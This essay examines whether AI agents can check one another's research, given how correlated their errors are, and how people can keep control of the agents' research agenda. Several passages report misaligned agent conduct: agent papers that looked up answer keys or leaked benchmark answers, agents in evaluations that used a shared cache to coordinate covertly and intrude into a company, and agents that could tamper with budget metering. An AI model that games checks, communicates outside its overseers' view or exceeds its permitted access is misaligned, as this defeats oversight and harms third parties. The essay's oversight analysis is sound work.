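Suppose each of two models misses a flaw in 20% of the studies that have one. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of those studies. If their misses are correlated, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula

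both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' miss rates and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 20% and *r* at 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. Out of 100 flawed studies, about 14 would get past both models instead of 4.

Adding models helps less when they are correlated. If *n* models all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. At that correlation, no number of models is equivalent to more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

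| Correlation between misses | Flawed studies that both of two models miss | Share of one model's misses that the other catches | Effective number of checkers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% | 3.0 |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% | 1 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They had 15 openly available models from five families judge true and false statements, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of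 pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

Suppose the first model misses 20% of flaws, and the group can add either a related model that misses 10% or a more distantly related one that misses 20%. The related model's misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the first model's, and the other's have a correlation of 0.26. By the formula, 6.3% of flaws would get past both models if the group added the related one, and 8.2% if it added the other. A group should therefore prefer a more accurate checker to a more distantly related one if it can't have both.

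### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed on mistakes more often, and so did more capable models, even those from different developers. This suggests that shared mistakes may not disappear as models improve, although better models also make fewer mistakes.

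Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave a slightly worse result, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

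A model counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, since the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Human annotators aren't independent either. Kohli treated them as interchangeable and estimated that ten were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

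*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher figure for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The 0.77 therefore should not go straight into the formula for missed flaws, but unexpected events less easily explain the gap between models and people.

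Confidence doesn't reliably separate shared mistakes from correct answers. In an exploratory test of four models on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions that all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, both tended to be confident. A group that accepts a result because two confident models agree on it would accept such mistakes too.

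Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests, which can overstate or understate how often models share mistakes. Models that prefer the same answer letter will share mistakes unrelated to the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such a preference produced the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for their overall skill, although one small model was responsible for most of it. But a multiple-choice test can hide a shared blind spot, because some model in a large group will pick the right letter by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on a hard science benchmark and found almost no questions that all of them failed when the answers were listed. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that every model failed. On open-ended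 tasks, estimates based on pairs of models understated these shared failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Research has no list of answers, so the open-ended results are the better guide to replication.

### Hypotheses from twelve models

A group might also hope that a model from a second developer would suggest different research. Bisht and colleagues tested this with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, four of which anyone can download. They used 50 papers from a conference track on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

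Each model did two tasks for every paper and gave ten answers to each. In one task, it read a summary of the experiments and tried to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the models should agree, and their answers provide a reference point for high similarity. In the other task, the model read the full paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend it. Many different answers could be good, so Bisht and colleagues expected much more variety.

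They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, where 1 means the method can't tell the texts apart. They also calculated an effective number of distinct hypotheses. For ten proposals, this would be 10 if the proposals had nothing in common and 1 if they were all the same.

| New hypotheses extending a paper | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among one model's repeated proposals | 0.72 | 0.76 |
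| Similarity among proposals from different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number, ten proposals from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number, one proposal from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The new hypotheses were less alike than the answers to the first task, but replacing one model with ten still added less than one distinct hypothesis. The downloadable models converged as much as the others. Longer answers were only modestly more similar, so length doesn't account for much of the result.

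Any sensible extension of a paper on battery materials will mention batteries, which raises the similarity scores. The effect is the same for one model as for ten, so the small gain from adding models is better evidence than the scores themselves. The measure may also be too coarse. Two hypotheses that name different compounds could be rated almost identical and still lead a chemist to do quite different experiments.

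These figures describe ideas rather than errors, so they can't go into the formulas above. They suggest that asking another developer's model for proposals does little to broaden a narrow list. If the street-tree laboratory's agents stopped proposing root studies, the group would do better to ask a soil scientist than another model. Bisht and colleagues also doubt that additional AI systems can replace the criticism and replication attempts that a mistaken scientist faces from colleagues.

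### Reading a paper and running its code

The largest test of agents checking one another is *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint site alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that auditing agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested.

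The agents did much worse at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal this mistake, since it would return the same numbers.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal in the final week and processed 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The journal's referees, which read the papers without the code, recognised the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these described the limitation. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author would therefore have learned little from the objection.

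When credit ran out and the referees stopped, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

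Text-only reviews were still useful for identifying possible problems. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Tests of major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A text-only referee can point to a weak spot with little effort, but someone has to run a test to find out whether it matters.

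Running code didn't make the agents independent of one another. About two-thirds of them used Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same families shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises a similar experience from a protein design competition, where a team gave some agents a separate reviewer role. This helped, but the reviewers sometimes accepted mistakes because they shared assumptions with the agents they were checking.

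King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, take a much more favourable view of written reviews, finding that AI reviews were better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This does not really conflict with the less favourable view, because human referees seldom run an author's code either. An AI referee can write a better review than a professor and still have no way of knowing that a program looked up the answers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that one AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation", and reports that reviewers with access to a project's files uncovered three kinds of failure.

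MoltJournal, which the political scientist Petter Törnberg launched in November 2026, tries to make review panels more varied. Its software draws each panel from different model families where possible. Agents submit, review and revise papers under five rules that the software enforces, and they earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. Anyone can download the record of every submission, review and decision. MoltJournal follows earlier experiments such as Agents4Science, which *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers.

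With the average correlation that Kohli measured, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 independent reviewers. The public record would let outsiders calculate the real figure for MoltJournal. They would have to look at which flaws the reviewers missed, because disagreement about whether to publish can be misleading. A strict model and a lenient one will often disagree even if neither notices a leaked answer key. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, reports that models' recommendations on the same papers differed by a factor of six.

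### Training an agent to replicate

Most agents learn to finish well-defined tasks, but a replicator has to fill gaps, because a paper never describes everything its authors did. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues presented Faraday, an agent they trained on Replica, a set of practice tasks they had built.

Replica contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. For each task, a model removes one results figure from a paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access and a seventh of a powerful processor, and has one hour to rebuild the experiment and draw the missing figure. If the original experiment was too large, the agent must design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

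Claude Opus 4.7 writes a marking scheme for each task without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5 then marks the agent's work, with access to that figure, the agent's code and a full record of its actions. The marks cover how closely the agent's figure resembles the original, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used the available computing time, and how honest the agent was.

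Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone, on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on and 60% of unseen tasks from other sciences.

The other agents' failures show why a matching figure isn't enough. One task came from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring a game and then uses them on new problems. Faraday had its agent learn the skills and then tested them on the new problems. In its best attempt, Claude supplied a ready-made library that included the skills needed for those problems, so it never tested whether learned skills carry over.

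Replica's scores depend heavily on GPT-5.5, which both writes Faraday's code and marks the result. If GPT-5.5 tends to simplify experiments in a particular way, it may fail to penalise that simplification when it defeats the experiment's purpose. Human experts provide a partial check. Agreement between the marking model's rankings and the experts' was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of the marking model disagreed. In 29 of the 41 cases where the marking model had rated Faraday's work much higher, the experts also preferred it to both rivals' work.

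Another problem with using such an agent as a safeguard is that the marking scheme rewards a close match with the published figure and support for the published claim. The street-tree laboratory would want a replicator to report it if dense soil made no difference, but training on well-known results could bias the agent toward confirmation. Falck and colleagues don't test for this. ReplicatorBench, described in the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, deals with the problem by including studies that failed to replicate. It also scores agents on whether they stick to a preregistered plan.

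### Making the second check more independent

AI replication may still be useful even though current models are highly correlated. A group could choose models with different training data, withhold the first agent's conclusions, test both models on problems that people have designed, or settle the matter with a physical experiment. Some of these remedies add much more independence than others.

Using models from different developers helps less than it could because developers draw on much of the same published text and train their models to give answers that human raters prefer. AI-written papers are now entering the literature, so later models from every developer will learn partly from earlier models. A group can still choose pairs of existing models that are less likely to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure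 Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured shared patterns by how well each pair's answers compressed together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Pairs with fewer shared patterns gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of their answers did not improve the prediction of shared errors.

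Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models in this way, and the groups' majority votes gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups. The improvement is real but modest, and the measurement behind it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation among the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2.

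Withholding conclusions takes little effort and prevents the second model from adjusting its analysis until it matches the first. The Society of AI Scientists offers some indirect support. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. But withholding a famous result may not help, because it may already be in the second model's training data. Scores on Replica were lower for more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contained less about them, though recent experiments also tend to need more computing power. Withholding conclusions also doesn't prevent a mistake that both models would make independently.

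Tests designed by people can reveal such mistakes because the correct answer doesn't come from a model. A member of the street-tree laboratory could shuffle the deaths among the trees, so that any link with soil density disappears, and check that both models report no effect. They could also plant ten known flaws in old studies and count how many each model misses and how many both miss. This would give the group its own estimate of the correlation between the models' errors.

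Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require anyone to know the answer. They ask two models separately about a claim and about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The test can't detect when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. A person's tests likewise cover only the mistakes that person thought of, although these may well differ from the ones a model would suggest.

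A physical experiment provides evidence that no model generated. If the group dug up the roots of twenty dying trees, neither developer's training data would affect the condition of the roots. Interpreting them would still take judgement, as Bisht and colleagues point out about laboratory measurements in general. Experiments are also scarce. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, but other researchers had independently made only 736 of them by the time the work was published. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partly informative. It proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis.

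AI replication is therefore a reasonably good way to catch coding errors and fragile analyses. It is weaker against the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which many studies rely on the same unstated assumption. A second model may share that assumption, and the remedies most likely to expose it, a test by a person or a physical experiment, take people's time.

### Choosing what to replicate

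Replication tests a claim that somebody has already decided to investigate, so it would not have stopped the street-tree laboratory's drift and could even have sped it up. If the group replicated five of its 29 finished reports at random, only about one would concern soil, so most of the confirmations, which funders like to see, would be of canopy findings.

The Society of AI Scientists shows that a community can improve its checking without asking a wider range of questions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier reports that 20% of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared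 with 90% of papers that people had published at leading conferences. Those conferences select for novelty, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between agents and ordinary researchers.

Agents can also take over the choice of what gets checked. In the protein design competition that Torres describes, the organisers used an AI system to select which submissions to test in the laboratory. They published the prompt containing the selection policy but didn't document the software that ran it. Even reliable laboratory tests could provide evidence only about the proteins this system selected.

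People can influence the research direction by choosing what to replicate, including unpublished work. In the street-tree laboratory, the agents stopped seven soil projects because they judged the readings too noisy. The head could give the raw readings to another developer's model, leave out the reason for stopping, and ask how small an effect the data could detect. If the second model found the data usable, the group could reopen the projects. If it also found them too noisy, a member could test one sensor by hand before the group decided whether to buy better ones. A person would have to request this check, because the stopped projects produced no report to replicate.

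## Rotating directions chosen by people

Rotation takes effect earlier than a log or a replication, because people choose the agents' research direction before anyone has chosen a study. The agents still choose the specific questions.

### Four ways to rotate

The simplest way is to give each agent a different starting direction. In the street-tree laboratory, one agent might begin with compacted soil, another with root fungi and another with leaf damage. This stops them from all starting with the idea the model is most likely to produce, but it doesn't keep them on their assigned directions afterwards.

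Members can also reset the directions every month or quarter by deciding again how many projects soil and canopy should each get, regardless of how many next steps the last reports listed. This breaks the cycle in which finished canopy projects lead to more canopy projects.

A laboratory can also replace the people who choose its research directions. Someone who has read canopy reports for two years may come to see canopies as the laboratory's subject. A newcomer doesn't start with that assumption and has no past decisions to defend.

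A group can also reserve a fixed share of its computing power for questions that no agent proposed. This lets work on a subject continue after the agents drop it from their list, and it gives members a reason to prepare their own questions.

The table shows how many of the laboratory's twelve monthly projects would be about soil under different arrangements. The agents stop pilots and list next steps at the same rates as before.

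| Arrangement | Soil projects in months 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Agents' list only | 8, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Members restore the original shares every third month | 8, 4, 1, 8, 4, 1 |
| Members reserve three projects a month for their own soil questions | 8, 6, 5, 4, 4, 4 |
| Members restore the original shares every month | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |

With the reserve, the number of soil projects stops falling at four, because four projects produce just enough next steps to win one of the other nine places. Different starting directions would not change the first row if the agents could move on after the first month. How often the members need to restore the shares depends on how fast the work drifts. If the ratio of soil to canopy fell by only 10% a month, soil would still have 62% of the projects in the third month, and a quarterly reset would be enough.

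### Nine agents with nine starting points

The best-known test of different starting directions comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

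Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different direction. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers pointed one agent towards tools for examining a model's internal workings and another towards reweighting the training data. They deliberately kept the directions vague, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes their description of each one as "very ambiguous and short".

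A second team of nine agents worked without assigned directions. They soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This team made much less progress than the first, though Anthropic notes that it still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

The comparison used only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the gap. The high score also came from one dataset, and a method the agents found brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Still, the narrowing is well documented. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The agents with assigned directions stayed spread out, while the others quickly bunched together.

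The agents were much worse at coming up with starting points. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. These clustered around self-training again, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the clustering but didn't remove it.

### Human ideas that made no difference

Four months later, a study by some of the same researchers seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults.

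Thirty teams of agents each received one human idea, and another 30 chose their own approach to the same faults. Each idea was a detailed training method. The agents given one were told to implement it faithfully and then improve on it, but to abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

In that comparison, all five agents in a team shared one human idea, so Chen and colleagues also tried giving each agent a different one. They ran seven teams with five human ideas, seven with one shared idea and seven with none, all working on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The teams with no human ideas finished highest, but the difference could be due to chance.

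The researchers measured variety in bits of Shannon entropy. If a team's recent methods are spread evenly over *n* families, the entropy is log₂ *n*, so 0 bits means a single family and 3 bits means equal use of all eight. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally used families, while teams with a shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

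Several differences between the studies could explain why assigned directions helped in April but human ideas didn't in August. The August ideas were specific, while the April directions were vague. The August agents were also newer, and every team first read a shared survey of the literature. The August agents may also have converged on good methods, whereas the April agents converged on a poor one. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

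### Variety, quality and control

The results look less contradictory when we consider the purpose of the human contribution. People can add variety, so that eight agents don't all pursue the same idea, but a program or a random draw from a textbook's table of contents could do that too. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which agents could test only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. These searches matched or beat the unrestricted ones on the main score.

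People can also bring better ideas, and the August comparison measured whether this helped. An expert's idea didn't raise the final score, at least where agents could try about 150 methods and get a reliable score for each. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, which may be true for this kind of problem.

Control means the group studies what people want it to study. Neither experiment tested this, because people had already chosen the problem and how to score it. The unguided teams in August chose how to reduce sycophancy, but they didn't decide whether sycophancy deserved more attention than deception. That decision is closer to what a funder means by a research direction, and people made it for all 60 teams.

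In the August result, the human ideas didn't improve the score, but they didn't measurably lower it either, so in this case people could have chosen the starting point with almost no loss in performance. The entropy figures are less encouraging, because they show that starting some agents on a direction and leaving them with a shared leaderboard isn't enough to keep work going on it.

The starting point influences agents more when they propose ideas without trying to improve a test score. Tang and Yang measured how far ideas moved from the five papers each agent started from. The average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5% of the agents' ideas contained a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering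 and the natural sciences.

The gap in distance comes partly from the comparison itself, since a human paper may cite one of the five in passing while being about something else. The figures on questions and methods don't have this problem, and they suggest that whoever picks an agent's reading list mostly picks its question. Changing the model had much less effect. Ideas from different models in the same research area were closer together on average than human papers. Mathematics was the only one of the twelve fields where the agents' ideas weren't more tightly clustered than people's.

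### Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes what happened when one person set a single direction for a large population of agents. Its Research City has had some ten thousand agents, organised into labs under a few hundred "principal investigators", which are also agents. One human, called the mayor, announces calls for proposals but never tells a lab what to work on. Each principal investigator in an invited lab either applies or explains why it declined. Three AI judges score every proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals receive computing credit.

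Asaria and colleagues tried to build in variety. Some principal investigators have instructions to propose risky work that others have avoided, some to extend promising results, and some to try to refute them. Labs also have different mandates and share their findings at periodic conferences, which gives them time to test different approaches before everyone learns which is ahead.

The mayor's first direction was to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. The call named no technique. After reading the literature, the labs proposed to study growth, building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch, and the city's work converged on it. One early lab measured a small gain but couldn't say whether the compute total should include the smaller model's training. Another found that growth looked better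 or worse depending on whether that training was included. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed along with the work.

One later call went to every lab. A lab that had played no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and to count the computing power used to train the small model toward the large model's total. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Several labs that had never exchanged a message tested whether growth does better under this stricter accounting, and their answers differed. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet.

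Asaria and colleagues count this as a success for their design, since a central planner would have had to guess in advance that the accounting was the problem. That is fair, and following up a promising result is ordinary good science. But the labs' first choice shaped everything the mayor asked for afterwards. If the labs had chosen another technique, the mayor would presumably be writing calls about that one instead. The mayor kept all formal powers but used them to follow the agents, which is very close to agenda capture.

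The mayor could easily have widened the search. When the mayor issued a call that named no direction, labs proposed topics unrelated to growth. To compare growth with other techniques, the mayor could have written a call about one of them before reading the latest papers. The built-in variety of temperaments did not produce that comparison on its own. The judge for boldness also scored proposals about twelve points lower on a 100-point scale than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh.

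The mayor also had too many proposals to read comfortably, with close to a hundred for one small call. Unlike people, agents aren't limited by the effort of writing each proposal. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging labs for applications, capping the number per lab or sorting proposals before the full review, but they haven't settled on one of these options.

### Reserving part of the compute

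The mayor controls the wording of calls, the list of invited labs, the instructions to the judges and the total amount of computing credit. Asaria and colleagues point out that the first three are text, which agents could rewrite if asked to improve the city's institutions, though the researchers have not yet asked them to do so. Agents couldn't change the total credit, so Asaria and colleagues call it the natural point of human control.

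The size of the pool determines how much research the agents do but not what it is about. If the mayor had halved Research City's budget, the city would probably have done half as much work on growth. A group that wants to steer the research has to divide the pool. For example, it could set aside a quarter of the credit that only a named person can release, and only for a question that a person wrote before seeing the agents' list. A computing platform can enforce that with ordinary access controls, but it can't enforce a call's request for variety.

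A divided pool of computing still needs protection, because agents that can tamper with the software that meters a budget can get around the budget. In one Research City project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. Asaria and colleagues also recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations used a shared software cache as a message board and coordinated an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

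### Why delayed sharing keeps options open

Research City's conferences draw on work in the philosophy of science. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists learning from their own experiments and from one another's. In some settings, communities whose members knew less about their colleagues' results were more reliable but took longer to reach a conclusion.

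Suppose a new way of measuring roots works 60% of the time and the usual way works 50% of the time, but nobody knows the new method's success rate yet. Six laboratories each try it ten times. A laboratory gives up on the method if fewer than five of its tries succeed, which has a 17% chance of happening. If the laboratories keep their results to themselves, the chance that all six give up is about one in 47,000. If they pool their 60 results and give up when fewer than 30 are successes, the chance is about 4%. Pooling makes each laboratory less likely to abandon the better method, but if they do abandon it, nobody is left using it who could discover the mistake.

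The laboratories do have to share eventually, or one in six will keep using the worse method. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes the ideal as variety that lasts "long enough so that individuals do not discard theories too quickly" and then gives way to agreement. Zollman found that limiting information or giving scientists extreme initial beliefs helped, but doing both made the disagreement last too long. A group that assigns firm directions and also delays sharing might run into the same problem.

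Another reason for caution is that the advantage of limited communication depends heavily on the simulation's settings, as *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that variety does harm when it stops scientists from quickly agreeing on a theory that works. They suggest that funding bodies coordinate topics, which is close to rotation.

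Experiments on sharing information among agents have given mixed results. Wen and colleagues got the best performance when every agent had a full copy of the others' findings. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, a team of agents achieved 17.1% of the possible reduction in the target fault instead of 23.3%, though they tried this only once. But agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* crowded around an early leader when they could see one another's scores.

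In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for agents to communicate while looking for formulas to fit scientific data. Each team had 50 attempts per problem. Agents that read one another's work in a chain did worse than agents working alone, while full sharing made no clear difference. The largest gain came from dividing the 50 attempts among ten independent agents instead of giving them all to one, which reduced the error on a typical problem by about 22%. Independent agents also tried a wider range of formulas, but Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between that range and the quality of the answer.

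The delay may matter more for more capable agents. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that extra reasoning capability led agents to herd into the most informative paths, which reduced the variety of what they explored. A sensible compromise would let agents share everything immediately within a direction, but share results across directions only on set dates. The soil agents could then help one another without seeing every day that the canopy agents were getting cleaner results.

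### Fixed terms, borrowed staff and lotteries

Funding agencies have rotated people for decades. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, reports in *Innovation at DARPA* (2016) that its programme managers generally serve for four or five years. Their identity badges show the date they must leave. Programme managers supply most of the agency's topics, so replacing them also changes what it studies. New managers have no loyalty to existing projects and feel free to cut unproductive parts. DARPA also warns that veterans may cite an old failure as proof that an idea can't work, even when new technology has made it possible.

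This evidence comes almost entirely from DARPA's own staff. The agency helped create the internet and stealth aircraft, but it also had a large budget, unusual freedom and a high tolerance for failure, so nobody can say how much the fixed terms contributed.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows working scientists, known as rotators, usually from universities. They come for up to two years and can stay for another two, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA case study* (2022). Rotators had real power over the agenda because they served as programme officers, who make the final funding decisions. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) reported that roughly 30% of programme officers were rotators.

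It is hard to tell what difference rotators made. The government's audit agency, GAO, reported in 2018 that the NSF had not fully evaluated the results of using them, partly because they worked alongside permanent staff. Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020) measured one effect on careers in *The value of insiders as mentors*, finding that new assistant professors won more small and medium-sized grants after a rotator returned to their department.

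The programme has since shrunk. Zhang (2026) reports in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that NSF leaders planned to cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70 and moved them out of supervisory posts. An NSF official said that the agency had kept temporary staff whose skills "would support administration priorities" and let other appointments lapse. Whoever picks the newcomers can therefore steer the agenda through them. A laboratory that asked an AI agent to shortlist its next head of research would risk letting the agent steer its agenda in the same way.

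Lotteries remove part of the choice from everyone. In *Research Funding: The Case for a Modified Lottery* (2016), Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall propose that reviewers screen out weak grant applications and that funders then draw winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this for its Explorer Grants. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues report that 63% of the applicants who answered their survey accepted the lottery for these grants and 25% did not. Research City's design includes a similar draw among proposals near the funding line whenever judges can see applicants' reputations, so that early winners don't keep winning on reputation alone.

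A lottery takes away the advantage of being first on an agent's ranked list, but it doesn't change what is on the list. A random draw from the street-tree laboratory's list in the fourth month would have picked a canopy project every time. For any other kind of project to be chosen, the members would have had to add their own proposals to the draw.

### Deep work, salient topics and bad choices

Rotation can interrupt work just as it starts to produce results. In Chen and colleagues' study, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, so moving on at that point would have lost them about a fifth of it. Rotation does more harm to research that can't be scored quickly. A tree may take five years to die, and a group that changed direction every three months would never find out why. The group can avoid this by rotating only the budget for new projects and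 letting existing ones finish. DARPA's programmes typically last three to five years, with milestones that managers set at the start.

Handing work over is also easier with agents than with people. DARPA warns on its archive page *Our Research* that former programme managers may not be available to answer questions about their work. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, started a fresh agent session for each new method and relied on a memory file to carry over what the agents had learned. A person who takes over a direction still needs time to understand it, and a file doesn't shorten that time by much.

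People may rotate among topics that agents have already made prominent, and this problem is harder to solve. The mayor of Research City wrote every call personally but took the subject from the labs' papers. A newcomer who prepares by reading an agent's summary of the field may end up with the same list of topics as everyone else. People can write their directions before they open the latest reports. Judging by the agenda-setter model, even a rough alternative of their own would help. They can also consult people who don't read the reports, such as the city workers who dig up dead trees and have seen more roots than anyone in the laboratory.

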